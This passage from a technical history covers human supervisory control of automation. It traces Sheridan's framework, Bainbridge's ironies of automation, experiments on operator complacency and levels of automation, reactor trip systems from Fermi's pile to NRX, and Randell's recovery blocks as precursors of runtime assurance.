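The scope of supervisory control became much wider in the early 1980s. The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, formed a committee on human factors in 1980, and Sheridan was a member. The committee's 1983 report, *Research Needs for Human Factors*, gave one of its six chapters to supervisory control. The report applied the term to vehicles, including aircraft and ships; to continuous processes such as oil refining and power generation; and to robots and factory machines.

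In February 1983 the committee also held a two-day workshop in Sarasota, Florida, which Sheridan chaired. The nine specialists it brought there included researchers from NASA, the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse and the Risø National Laboratory in Denmark. The workshop report, which Sheridan edited with Robert Hennessy, gives two definitions of supervisory control. Under the strict definition, which is Sheridan's original one, the computer itself closes a control loop. The broader definition also includes a computer that only condenses data for a display, or turns a person's order into detailed actions without checking the result.

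The broad definition covered almost any modern control room, which made it somewhat less clear. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that the two cases may look the same to supervisors, who see and act only through the computer and may not know whether it is checking its own results.

The emphasis on each of the five functions is also different in process plants. The nut-removing arm finishes its job, whereas a refinery runs for months. The workshop report therefore considers the functions under four plant conditions: starting and stopping, normal operation, fault management, and maintenance. Planning matters most when the plant is starting or stopping, and intervening matters most during a fault.

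The workshop found many examples of supervisory control but had little theory to predict how well people would do it. Each existing model described one function, such as monitoring or planning, and none had been applied to more than one plant condition. Sheridan and Hennessy called the results of a decade of such modelling "not very promising" as a source of ready predictions, though they thought the work worth continuing. In 1984 the framework helped designers describe a system and ask who does what, but they could not use it to calculate whether the system would be safe.

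Sheridan's 1992 book, *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*, treats remote arms in space and under water, together with aircraft, other transport and process plants, as cases of the same relationship between a person and a computer.

### The safety monitor and the backup in Sheridan's framework

Monitoring is the supervisory function closest to the work of a safety monitor, although the supervisor watches for much more than danger. Sheridan and Hennessy come near the safety monitor's narrower concern in their list of ways supervisors fail, which includes acting too rarely or too weakly for the rate at which the system is drifting from where it should be. In the example of the car approaching the wall, a driver who looks up only every ten seconds fails in this way. The workshop report describes the danger in words but gives no way to compute how often the supervisor must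 act.

A supervisor who sees the plant only through the computer also lacks the independent view a safety engineer would want. A fault in the computer can corrupt both the control of the plant and the information the supervisor uses to judge that control.

Intervention corresponds to the switch to a backup controller, which in Sheridan's framework is a person. Sheridan and Hennessy write that one of the main roles of people in these systems is to take over when the automation fails or meets something its designers did not foresee. Engineers cannot verify such a backup, and the workshop report warns that the potential for wrong decisions is greatest in these emergencies.

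Any design that switches between two controllers has to make the switch itself safe, and Brooks had to do this before a person could serve as SUPERMAN's backup. While the computer moves the slave arm, the master arm stays where the operator left it. If the operator grabbed the master in an emergency and the slave immediately copied it, the slave would jump to the master's position, perhaps hitting something on the way. SUPERMAN therefore kept the difference between the two arms' positions at takeover and gradually reduced it to zero. Reducing it too slowly left the operator steering an arm that did not match the master, while reducing it too quickly disturbed the operator's movements.

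SUPERMAN also had some automatic protection. Whenever the computer was moving the arm, it continuously measured the force on every joint. If a force became excessive, the computer beeped rapidly, backed the arm away until the pressure eased, then stopped and waited for the operator. This protection paired a monitor with a simple backup action and, unlike the optional touch stop of 1967, was always on during computer control. But the computer that caused a collision also had to detect it and back away, and it reacted only after contact. It did not check the operator's commands in this way when the operator was in control.

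The only fully separate safeguards were much cruder. Each joint had its own fuse, with a lower rating for inexperienced operators, and a red panic button cut the power to the whole arm. A fuse needs no software, so it keeps working when the computer is wrong. But it can only cut power, which is safe for an arm on a laboratory bench and would be unsafe for an aircraft.

In the late 1970s, Sheridan's group listed the roles a computer might play beside a human operator. One was to watch over the operator and stand ready to take over if the operator failed. Auto GCAS has the same structure. But the list included no rule for when the computer should take over and no requirement that the computer's designers prove it sound.

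Neither the SUPERMAN design nor the workshop report's discussion of failures includes a requirement for a separate, verified controller to back up the working one. Such a requirement may appear elsewhere in Sheridan's writing, but the framework does not depend on it. The workshop report does call for trust, meaning that operators should rely on an automatic system about as much as it deserves. One of its example questions from an operator is whether an emergency subsystem will work "if put to the test". The report's remedies are clearer displays, better training and experience with the system, though verifying the subsystem beforehand would be another.

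Sheridan and Hennessy's discussion of formal control theory helps explain why they did not take that approach. The theory requires equations for the plant and a numerical measure of good performance. They argue that real processes are never fully understood and that people's goals are hard to state exactly, particularly when something unusual happens, so a person has to handle what the equations miss. Runtime assurance requires less of the equations, which have to describe only how the plant could violate a few written limits.

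The workshop report contains one clear case of separate automatic protection. When conditions in a nuclear power station become extreme, an electronic system inserts neutron-absorbing rods and injects coolant at high pressure without waiting for the operators. The operators take the follow-up actions and manage less threatening failures entirely by themselves. Sheridan and Hennessy mention this to show how the division of work between people and computers varies between industries. They present the system as equipment that power stations already had, and do not propose placing a similar system around the computer that a supervisor instructs.

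## 1976–2018: what was learned about people as monitors of automation

Sheridan's scheme relies on a person to notice when the computer goes wrong. In 1976 he and Gunnar Johannsen edited the conference volume *Monitoring Behavior and Supervisory Control*. By then, researchers had models of how often a person should look at an instrument and how a fault becomes noticeable. Over the next four decades, experiments showed that people busy with other work often fail to notice when automation they have grown used to fails.

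### How often to look, and what to look for

A person can read only one small dial at a time, so someone in charge of several has to sample them in turn. Sampling theory gives a minimum rate. A signal's bandwidth is, roughly, the highest frequency at which it varies. As EC&M's *Understanding Sample Rate* explains for electrical instruments, the sampling rate must be more than twice the bandwidth. If the bandwidth is W cycles per second, the time between looks must therefore be shorter than

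T = 1/(2W)

An observer must look at a pointer with a bandwidth of 0.5 cycles per second at least once every second, but at one with a bandwidth of 0.05 only once every ten seconds. If each look takes 0.4 seconds, the fast pointer takes up 40 per cent of the observer's time and the slow one 4 per cent. Three fast pointers would take up 120 per cent, so the observer would have to neglect one of them.

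The psychologist John Senders tested whether people behave this way. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, reported strong support for simple theories of how often and how long people look at each instrument. They also suggested that people may use what they saw last time to decide when to look again. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018), in *Visual sampling processes revisited*, tested this by using modern eye-tracking equipment to repeat an experiment by Senders, in which five people watched six dials and looked more often at those with a higher bandwidth. The new results closely resembled the old ones, but they also showed that people did not look at regular intervals. The chance of a look depended on the pointer's angle and speed.

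These habits suit a dial that moves. Good automation holds a variable steady, so its pointer has a bandwidth close to zero and moves too little to attract much attention. Under the sampling rule, the observer hardly needs to look at it. But the rule works only while the signal keeps behaving as before, and a failure changes that behaviour.

Looking also has a cost, because the supervisor has other things to do. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, which Sheridan published in 1970, gives a procedure for choosing the interval with the best overall payoff, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each look. A simple case shows the trade-off. Suppose each look costs c, and the squared error grows by g every second until the next look. With an interval T, the average loss per second is

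L = c/T + gT/2

The first term is the loss from looking and the second is the loss from error. The total loss is smallest when T = √(2c/g). If c is 50 and g is 1, the best interval is ten seconds and the total loss is 10 per second. Looking every five or every twenty seconds raises it to 12.5.

An interval chosen this way can be efficient on average but still dangerous. A supervisor who looks every ten seconds will miss four out of five dangers that last two seconds. Including the harm from an accident in the calculation would shorten the interval, but the supervisor would then have less time for everything else.

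*Supervisory sampling and control* describes an experiment with a similar measure of loss, in which people had to predict a randomly varying signal. They tended to avoid long intervals between samples, even when these were best. People may therefore look too often when sampling is their main task.

A supervisor who looks in time still has to recognise the fault. In 1976, Eliezer Gai and Renwick Curry modelled how this happens. Their observer predicts each reading, compares it with the actual one, and adds up the discrepancies until the total is large enough to report a failure. Suppose the observer ignores the first unit of each discrepancy and reports a failure when the remainders add up to 5. One look is then enough to detect a fault that shifts the reading by 6 units, but a 2-unit shift takes five looks, or about 50 seconds at one look every ten seconds.

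Automation can also hide the discrepancy. If a tank starts to leak, an automatic controller may open the supply valve further and keep the level normal. The operator sees nothing wrong until the valve is fully open and the level falls, and by then the leak may be too large to control.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers who try to eliminate the operator leave that operator with the tasks they could not automate, usually watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Failures tend to require unusual actions under time pressure, so the operator then needs more skill than average, but has had little practice after months of watching.

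Some steps in this argument rest on much better evidence than others.

| Step | Support that Bainbridge offers |
|---|---|
| Experienced operators bring a process to a new level smoothly, while beginners make it oscillate | Several studies of process operators |
| Manual skill fades without use | No study cited |
| Knowledge of the plant fades without use, and grows only through practice | A comparison with forgotten school subjects |
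| Operators need time to build up a picture of what the plant is doing | Her own earlier work, and operators' habit of arriving 15 to 30 minutes early |
| People cannot watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour | Mackworth's vigilance experiments |
| People cannot check a faster computer's decisions as it makes them | Reasoning from the computer's greater speed and precision |

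Bainbridge's article gives the least evidence for its central claim, that skills fade without use. Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler tested this claim on 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator in 2014. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were still fairly good, even when they seldom practised them. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. These results support Bainbridge's point about knowledge more than her point about manual skill. A process operator who never touches the controls might lose more manual skill than a pilot who still flies some landings by hand.

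Applying vigilance research to control rooms also involves extrapolation. In Mackworth's best-known task, people had to watch a pointer move in regular steps and report an occasional double step. Control-room work is more varied, but a control room may go months without a serious fault.

Bainbridge's remedies all have drawbacks. Operators can control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, but a simulator can't prepare them for specific faults that nobody has anticipated. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Designers can add alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarm system itself has failed. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation, which seldom requires operators to intervene, may require the most operator training.

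She also cites Ephrath and Young, who found that overall control in a complex cockpit simulator was better with an autopilot, although people did better by hand when controlling only a single loop. Her argument is about the drawbacks of using a person as the backup, and a plant may still be safer with automation. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, used case studies from three fields to see which of the ironies persisted.

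### Experiments on missed failures

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) reported two experiments that used a simplified flight simulation. Participants used a joystick to keep a target centred, pumped fuel between tanks, and watched four gauges for readings that drifted out of range.

In the first experiment, software took over one of the three tasks for ten minutes at a time. Parasuraman and colleagues deliberately made it perform badly at times, for example by letting the target drift. Participants who were supposed to note these lapses reported 50 per cent of them in the joystick task, 40 per cent in the meter task and 25 per cent in the fuel task. They were asked for reports only after some of the blocks, and never during one, so they may have noticed some lapses and forgotten them. Returning to manual control caused no lasting loss of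 performance, but ten minutes is far too short to test Bainbridge's claim about fading skill.

The second experiment tested for complacency, which means failing to watch closely because one assumes without good reason that all is well. The 24 participants, aged 19 to 43, always did the joystick and fuel tasks by hand while a computer monitored the meters and corrected most faults. Of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block, the computer always caught 14 for some participants and always caught 9 for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and 9 from block to block. Participants had ten seconds to catch any fault the computer missed, and had been told it was not completely reliable.

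The groups did not differ significantly in the first block. From the second block onwards, participants with the changing computer caught significantly more of the faults it missed than participants with the constant one did. Their detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the rate for the constant groups stayed low. In the last two blocks, the computer caught no faults. The constant groups then improved, but still did worse than the others.

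A person's poor monitoring is hard to notice while the computer works. If the computer catches 14 of 16 faults and the person catches half of the remaining two, together they catch 15 of 16, or 94 per cent. If the computer then fails completely and the person still catches only half of the faults left to them, the total falls to 8 of 16.

Parasuraman and colleagues were surprised to find no significant difference in watchfulness between the two constant groups, even though the computer missed seven faults in every block for one group and two for the other. Constancy seemed to matter more than reliability, at least within this range. The participants had little training, and even the better computer missed one fault in eight, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about experts supervising equipment that fails once in several years. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency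 to limit such experts' performance too, but they had not tested this.

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people detected failures very efficiently when watching the meters was their only task, however reliable the automation was. Competition for attention therefore explains the result better than boredom does. Participants missed failures while they were busy with other tasks, unlike Mackworth's observers, who missed signals because too little was happening.

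In 2000, Neville Moray, who had attended Sheridan's 1983 workshop, and Toshiyuki Inagaki disputed the word "complacency", arguing that a missed failure does not by itself show that someone watched too little. Even an observer who divides attention as well as possible will miss some events, as the ten-second example shows. To call people complacent, an experimenter has to show that they looked less often than they should have. The objection is sound, but it concerns whether the observer is to blame. A designer who wants a dependable monitor has the same problem either way, because the failures still go undetected.

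In 2014, Li, Wickens, Sarter and Sebok tested how different amounts of automation affected 36 people operating a simulated remote-controlled robotic arm of the kind used in space. In some conditions the automation only gave advice, while in others it did more of the camera selection and steering. On some runs, either the steering automation or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed. More automation improved performance and reduced workload when it worked, but it made the consequences of a failure much worse. Li and colleagues recommended an intermediate amount.

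Endsley and Kaber had found a similar pattern in 1999 with 30 people on a different control task. Automation helped most when it carried out the actions, but people who no longer did that work themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. In both experiments the person was the backup controller, and became less effective in that role when more of the job was automated.

### Four stages of automation

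Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* in 2000. It addresses a weakness of the 1978 scale, which assigned a single level of automation to a decision and covered little of the work before and after it. The model divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation, from low to high.

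A car approaching a wall shows why this helps. A collision warning measures the distance and calculates that the car will soon be unable to stop in time, which automates the first two stages to a high level. The driver still decides whether to brake and presses the pedal. An automatic emergency brake performs all four stages. Cruise control with no distance sensor adjusts the speed by itself but cannot detect the wall. A single number would capture little of the difference between these three devices.

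The designer first proposes levels of automation and asks how they would affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skill. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and what the consequences of a wrong action would be, and revises the levels if necessary. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens were fairly comfortable with a high level of automation for gathering and analysing information, if it was reliable. They were more cautious about automating decisions where a mistake would be serious.

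The model therefore accounts for the human weaknesses found in the experiments, but it gives no formula for weighing them. Two designers could apply it to the same aircraft, weigh complacency differently and choose different levels of automation.

### Appropriate trust

Sheridan and Hennessy had already said that operators should rely on automation about as much as it deserves. In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See explain what this requires. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve a goal when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is what the person then does. A pilot may distrust an autopilot but use it anyway because they have too much else to do.

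Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. They also define resolution, which is how far trust changes when capability changes, and specificity, which is how well trust distinguishes between parts of a system or between one moment and the next. A driver who trusts a car's automatic brake less on ice than on a dry road has good specificity.

The two constant groups in the complacency experiment seem to show poor resolution, because they were equally watchful even though one group's computer caught 14 faults and the other's caught 9. This is an inference about their trust, since Parasuraman and colleagues measured only detection.

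People can base their trust in automation on how it has performed, how it works, or what its designers intended it to do. Past performance is a weak guide to rare failures, because a system that has worked a thousand times may still fail in a new situation. Lee and See therefore want displays that also show how the automation works and where its limits are.

Too little trust in automation also causes problems. *Humans and Automation*, by Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), calls over-reliance "misuse" and neglect "disuse", and says that false alarms commonly cause disuse because designers forget how rare the real danger is. If a detector makes 10,000 checks and only one involves a real danger, a false alarm rate of 1% in the safe checks will produce about 100 false alarms, and at most one real one. An operator who learns to ignore such a detector is responding reasonably. False alarms are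 a more serious problem when a system takes control whenever it detects danger, and pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended on solving that problem.

### The dispute over levels

Critics thought that levels of automation misrepresented how people and machines work together. Bainbridge reported an early version of this complaint, aimed at the older practice of listing what people and machines each do best and assigning tasks accordingly. The complaint was that such lists left out how the two would fit together and how the operator would stay skilled and motivated. H. McIlvaine Parsons, a human factors researcher writing in the late 1980s, preferred to speak of combining tasks rather than allocating them. He also wanted evidence about supervisory control from working systems, as well as from the laboratory studies that had launched the idea.

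In 2002 David Woods, who had also attended Sheridan's workshop, and Sidney Dekker directed the criticism at the 2000 model itself. They argued that a machine changes the work, creates new tasks and makes people adapt, rather than simply replacing a person in a fixed piece of work. When a computer takes over steering a robotic arm, for example, the operator has to work out what the computer is about to do. A scale of who does what leaves out that new task. Dekker and Woods thought designers should ask how people and machines can work together.

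In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, took up the criticism and recommended that the department stop using levels of autonomy. A year later Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw and two others listed the belief in such levels among the "seven deadly myths" of autonomous systems.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that Dekker and Woods had misdescribed their model. They also defended workload, situation awareness and trust as measurable concepts supported by a large body of experiments. Further support came in 2014, when Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved, but performance after a failure got worse. The harm was most likely when the automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. The model distinguishes between these two stages, so the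 result is evidence that it has predictive value.

The debate over levels of automation continued in 2018, when a journal published David Kaber's article on the assumptions behind the levels, along with several replies. Wickens and Endsley defended the approach. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who studied operators in realistic nuclear control-room simulators, suggested that designers might do better to abandon the levels.

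The defenders have the better case on prediction, at least for laboratory tasks in which the experimenter can vary the automation and make it fail. But the critics are right that a level of automation leaves out much of what makes people and computers work well together. Bainbridge, crediting Enstrom and Rouse, points out that an operator needs to know which tasks the computer is handling and how. Two systems at the same level can differ greatly in how well they show this.

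### Hazards too fast for a person

Bainbridge sorted failures by how quickly they develop. If a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is wrong, a manual shutdown will do. If there is less time, highly practised responses may give the operator enough time for a proper diagnosis. If the failure develops within a few seconds, a reliable automatic response is necessary "whatever the investment needed". She wrote that engineers should not build the process if they cannot provide such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

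Even an alert expert takes time to react, so the last case does not depend on complacency or fading skill. The experiments strengthen this conclusion by showing that a supervisor who is busy with something else may not have started looking.

Sheridan accepted this conclusion. The 2000 model allows full automation of a decision when people cannot respond in time, and its example is the automatic insertion of a nuclear reactor's control rods. Inagaki, Moray and Makoto Itoh had already proposed an extra level for emergencies, numbered 6.5, at which the computer acts at once and tells the person what it is doing. This avoids the delay at level 6, where the computer waits for a possible veto, and the confusion that might arise at level 7, where it reports only after acting.

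An automatic monitor can fail too, so the problem of monitoring remains. Bainbridge asked who would notice a broken alarm system, and the evidence on rare failures suggests that a person often would not. This is a reason to establish beforehand that the monitor works, but the research on operators provided no way to do this.

Opposition came mainly from people concerned about authority. Charles Billings, who worked on cockpit automation at NASA, argued in the 1990s that pilots carry the final responsibility for a flight and so must remain in command. That principle is hard to reconcile with a machine that pilots cannot overrule, however quickly it reacts. Bainbridge expected the public to refuse high-risk systems with no human component. She also named the reactor "rather than an aircraft" as her example of a process that can fail within seconds, and did not consider aircraft the typical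 case for automatic protection. But a fighter flying at 600 miles per hour covers 880 feet in a second, so its pilot may have no more time to react near the ground than a reactor operator has.

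## 1940s–1987: automatic trips, recovery blocks and other kinds of supervisory control

Bainbridge's example of a process that can fail within seconds was the nuclear reactor, and reactors had separate automatic protection 25 years before Ferrell and Sheridan wrote about supervising a remote arm. This protection is called a trip: when a measurement passes a limit, equipment outside the normal controls shuts the plant down. In the 1970s computer scientists developed something similar for software, with an automatic test and a second program in reserve. Other engineers used "supervisory control" for systems that had little to do with Sheridan's.

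### Safety rods in the first reactor

On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's group at the University of Chicago started the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium inside. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, and the reaction grows if each split causes more than one other on average. Cadmium and boron absorb neutrons, so the group could slow the reaction by pushing rods containing either into the pile.

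Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, describes one rod for regulating the reaction and two safety rods for stopping it. Two motors moved the regulating rod, one inwards and the other outwards. The operator could run them by hand or let them run automatically, pushing the rod in when there were more neutrons than the operator wanted and pulling it out when there were fewer. During normal operation, an electromagnetic catch held each safety rod outside the pile against the pull of a weight. If the catch released, the weight drew the rod into the pile in about two seconds.

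The safety circuits had neutron detectors separate from those used for regulation. There were three, and each could open a relay in a common circuit called the "SCRAM" line. If any relay opened, the safety rods went in and a motor started driving the regulating rod in, whatever the operator or the automatic regulator was doing. A power cut would also have sent the safety rods in, because they stayed out only while current flowed to the catch.

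The pile therefore had the basic structure of runtime assurance, with a primary controller, a separate monitor, and a backup that overrode the primary controller. Fermi's report stayed secret until 1951, but Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the atomic bomb project, had already mentioned the two safety rods and the automatic control rod.

People stood by in case the automatic rods failed. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), the physicist Norman Hilberry was ready with an axe to cut a rope that held back an emergency rod, and three men on a platform were ready to flood the pile with a cadmium solution. According to a popular story, "scram" comes from "safety control rod axe man". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rejects this story in *Putting the Axe to the 'Scram' Myth* and traces the word to Volney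 Wilson, whose team built the shutdown circuits. Wilson reportedly answered "You scram out of here" when someone asked him what to do after pressing the red button.

The automatic rod had already tripped that morning because its limit was too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch. Accounts differ on how the reaction was stopped that afternoon. According to the U.S. Department of Energy booklet, which relies on postwar interviews, Fermi ordered a rod in after the reaction had run for 28 minutes. Fermi wrote in his own report that the automatic safety device stopped it. His version is probably better evidence because he wrote the report while the group was still preparing a second pile.

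The first pile changed slowly enough for a person to control. With all the cadmium removed, the neutron intensity doubled about once a minute, and the group found manual regulation so easy that they hardly used the automatic regulator. They had built elaborate controls because they did not know beforehand how the pile would behave. Engineers use runtime assurance for a similar reason, although they are usually uncertain mainly about the controller.

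The safe limit for a trip depends on how fast the reaction can grow. If the intensity doubles every τ seconds and the rods take t seconds to go in, then after the trip the intensity can still grow by a factor of up to

2^(t/τ)

For the first pile, with t = 2 and τ = 60, that is an increase of about 2.3 per cent. If a reactor's power could double every second, it would quadruple in the same two seconds, so the trip limit would have to be no more than a quarter of the power at which damage begins. The limit marks the edge of a safe set, which an engineer works out in advance for the fastest possible rise. The reactor trips at the same limit when power rises slowly, even though the rods could have stopped that rise safely much later.

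### When the rods jam

A trip protects a reactor only if the rods enter the core. NRX, a research reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, started in 1947 with 18 shut-off rods driven into the core by compressed air. In their 1962 conference paper *Control and Safety in the Operation of the NRX and NRU Reactors*, Breckon and Collins explain that each rod moved inside a close-fitting tube, where any foreign material could jam it. Rods jammed 62 times in about five years.

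In December 1952 the reactor's power surged, and some of the rods failed to go in fully when released. The surge ended only when operators drained the heavy water by manual control. Heavy water slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, so the chain reaction stops without it. Lewis (1953), in *The Accident to the NRX Reactor on December 12, 1952*, blamed a combination of mechanical defects in the rods and operating errors, neither of which would have caused serious trouble alone.

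The eighteen rods all had the same design and the same weakness, so the engineers who rebuilt the system added a second means of shutdown that worked differently. By 1956 NRX had six new rods that fell under gravity when a magnetic clutch released them, and six valves that opened automatically to drain the heavy water. Either the rods or the valves could shut the reactor down. If a clutch stuck, the shutdown signal made the motor drive that rod down, regardless of the control settings.

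The engineers also monitored the backup. An alarm sounded if any of the 12 rods and valves took more than two seconds to operate. If a second one was late, nobody could operate the reactor again until the superintendent cleared the fault with a key. This partly answers Bainbridge's question about who notices when the alarm system has failed, because the alarm revealed any slow rod or valve each time the backup operated. Breckon and Collins report that in the next five and a half years, four rods failed to descend completely, all during tests with the reactor shut down, and no valve failed to open.

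The accident also changed how operators used the rods during a shutdown. They had previously put every rod into the core while they changed the reactor's load of fuel and other materials, which left no rods to drop if a reaction started anyway. Under the new rule, they kept four rods raised and ready to drop.

### Voting and independence

Fermi's group shut the pile down if any one of three detectors showed danger. This makes a missed danger unlikely, but a single faulty detector can stop the reactor. The Canadian engineers chose a voting system in which at least two of three channels had to agree. Pearson, in *The Control of Canadian Nuclear Reactors*, dates Canada's distinctive approach to reactor control from 1953 and says that the NRX accident influenced it.

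Suppose each channel misses 1 in 100 real dangers and gives a false alarm in 1 out of 100 safe periods. If the channels fail independently, the results are as follows.

| Rule for shutting down | Chance of missing a danger | Chance of a needless shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Single channel | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of three channels | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 in 100 |
| Any two of three channels | About 3 in 10,000 | About 3 in 10,000 |

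Two-out-of-three voting is worse at detecting danger than Fermi's rule but causes about a hundredth as many needless shutdowns. It also lets operators test one channel while the reactor runs, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* gives as one reason for using several channels. Without frequent tests, a broken channel may go unnoticed until someone needs it.

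Later reactors kept this basic arrangement. In one design that the NRC describes, four channels receive independent inputs, and any two of them can trip the reactor. In another, the protection system opens breakers that cut power to the rod drives, and the rods fall into the core. Like the catch of 1942, these drives need power to keep the rods out.

Boyd's *Containment and Siting Requirements in Canada* explains the reasoning behind such separation. Boyd worked for Canada's Atomic Energy Control Board, which divided each plant into three parts: the process equipment that normally runs the reactor, the protective devices, and the containment that would hold in any radioactive material. The board allowed dangerous faults in the process equipment no more than once in three years. It allowed the protective devices and the containment each to be out of working order for no more than 0.003 of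 the time, or about 26 hours a year.

If the three parts fail independently, a dangerous fault will coincide with a failure of the protective devices about once in 1,000 years, because 1/3 × 0.003 = 0.001. All three parts will fail together about once in 333,000 years. No one could run a plant long enough to test the last figure directly, so the board chose a limit for each part that operators could confirm in a few years, and multiplied the limits.

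The multiplication is invalid if a single fault can disable two parts at once. Boyd calls this a "cross-linked" fault. If 1 in every 100 dangerous process faults also disabled the protective devices, the two failures would occur together about once in 300 years from this cause alone, more than three times the rate calculated for independent faults. The board therefore required the shutdown system to be independent of the system that regulated the reactor.

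Boyd adds that the shutdown system must act fast enough to prevent significant damage to the fuel after any failure of the regulating system. Designers had to consider a regulating system that drives the power up as fast as physically possible. As in runtime assurance, a designer who meets this requirement does not have to predict how the regulating system will fail.

By this standard, the rebuilt NRX was only partly independent. From 1958, three of the six valves that drained the heavy water in an emergency also regulated the reactor's power by adjusting the water level, and the start-up control electronics contained some of the trips. The six shut-off rods did not also regulate power. Even when a monitor worked, the backup could fail. *Investigation of N Reactor Scram of September 30, 1970* records that the N Reactor at Hanford in Washington State received an automatic shutdown signal based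 on its coolant flow, but its safety rods did not respond as they should have.

Reactor engineers had thus worked out much of the argument for separate protection by the time supervisory control appeared. They also had a simple backup. Inserting the rods stops the chain reaction, although the fuel still needs cooling.

### Recovery blocks

Spare hardware helps when a component wears out, because the spare is probably still good. Software does not wear out but fails because of design mistakes, which an exact copy also contains. Brian Randell, a computer scientist at Newcastle University, therefore proposed using a different program as the spare. He presented this method, called the recovery block, in *System structure for software fault tolerance* (Randell, 1975) at a conference on reliable software in Los Angeles.

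Suppose a program has to sort a list of numbers. The programmer writes a fast, complicated version as the primary program and a slower, simpler one as the alternate. The programmer also writes an acceptance test, which checks that the numbers are in ascending order and have the same total as before. *Backward error recovery*, a set of lecture notes on the method, describes what happens when the computer reaches the block:

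1. It runs the primary program and saves the old value of any outside variable that the program changes.
2. It applies the acceptance test to the result, and leaves the block if the result passes.
3. If the result fails the test, or the program fails to finish, it restores the saved values and runs the alternate.
4. It tests the alternate's result in the same way. If no alternate succeeds, it reports an error.

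Restoring the old values keeps the alternate from starting with damaged data, since the primary program may have left the list half sorted or overwritten some of it.

The acceptance test has to be simpler than the program it checks, or it will probably contain as many mistakes. But a simple test can miss errors. For example, if a test for a sorting program checks only that the output is in order and has the same sum as the input, it will wrongly accept 2, 4, 6 as the sorted version of 5, 1, 6.

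The chance that the whole block fails is easy to calculate if its parts fail independently. Let p be the chance that the primary program fails, c the share of those failures that the test catches, and q the chance that the alternate fails. Assume also that the test never rejects a correct result. The block can then fail in two ways, with a total probability of

F = p(1 − c) + pcq

The first term is the probability that the primary program fails and the test misses it. The second is the probability that the test catches the failure but the alternate fails too. Suppose the primary program fails once in 1,000 runs, the test catches 99 per cent of its failures, and the alternate fails once in 10,000 runs. The first term is then 0.001 × 0.01, or 1 in 100,000, and the second is 0.001 × 0.99 × 0.0001, or about 1 in 10 million. The block fails about once in 100,000 runs, and in 99 per cent of those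 cases the test missed the primary program's failure.

A perfect alternate would therefore make almost no difference. A test that caught 99.9 per cent of failures would cut the block's failure rate to about 1.1 in a million, roughly a ninth of what it was. With these figures, any extra time should go into improving the test. The same holds for a monitor and a backup controller if the monitor is the weaker of the two.

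But the assumption of independence is doubtful. Two programmers who read the same ambiguous specification may misunderstand it in the same way, and the person who writes the test may share the misunderstanding. Some inputs are also difficult for everyone. Suppose two programs each fail on one in ten of the most difficult 1 per cent of inputs, and never on the rest. Each then fails once in 1,000 runs on average. Even if they fail independently on the difficult inputs, both fail together once in 10,000 runs, which is 100 times as often as independence across all inputs would predict.

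In the 1980s, experiments by John Knight and Nancy Leveson suggested that separately written versions of a program do not fail independently. If the alternate in the recovery block above fails in one-tenth of the cases in which the primary program has failed, the second term rises to about 1 in 10,000, and the block fails about 11 times as often as before. The alternate's quality then matters a great deal, particularly on the inputs on which the primary program fails.

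A recovery block has parts that correspond to the primary controller, the monitor and the backup. It resembles the Simplex architecture of the 1990s more closely than anything in Sheridan's early designs does. Like Simplex, it lets a complicated program run as long as a simpler one can take over. By the early 1980s researchers were also considering recovery blocks as a way to change software without making it less reliable.

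But a computer can restore only its own data. If a faulty program has accelerated a car towards a wall, restoring the old values will not move the car back. To use a recovery block safely, the computer must test each command before sending it and leave enough time for the alternate to run. If the car needs a new command every 50 milliseconds, and the primary program and the test take 40, the alternate and a second test must finish in the remaining 10.

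The test also has to check whether the command would keep the car in its safe set, since even an ordinary command like half throttle may carry the car out of it. A designer needs a model of the car to detect this, and a backup that can start from the car's current position and speed. Randell's method supplied neither, because he was concerned with errors in programs in general.

### Remote switches and calculated targets

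Electric utilities already used the term "supervisory control" for equipment that lets a dispatcher operate distant switches. The dispatcher presses a button in a control room, a circuit breaker opens at a substation miles away, and a signal comes back to show the breaker's new position. The term survives in "supervisory control and data acquisition", or SCADA, the usual name for such systems in power grids, pipelines and waterworks.

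As in Sheridan's scheme, a person gives orders from a distance, but the equipment in the substation may only carry out each order. Under the strict definition that Sheridan and Hennessy gave in 1984, this is not supervisory control unless a computer also closes a control loop itself. An operator who orders a remote computer to hold the voltage between two limits, and leaves it to make the adjustments, is supervising in this sense, while one who orders the breaker to open is working by remote control.

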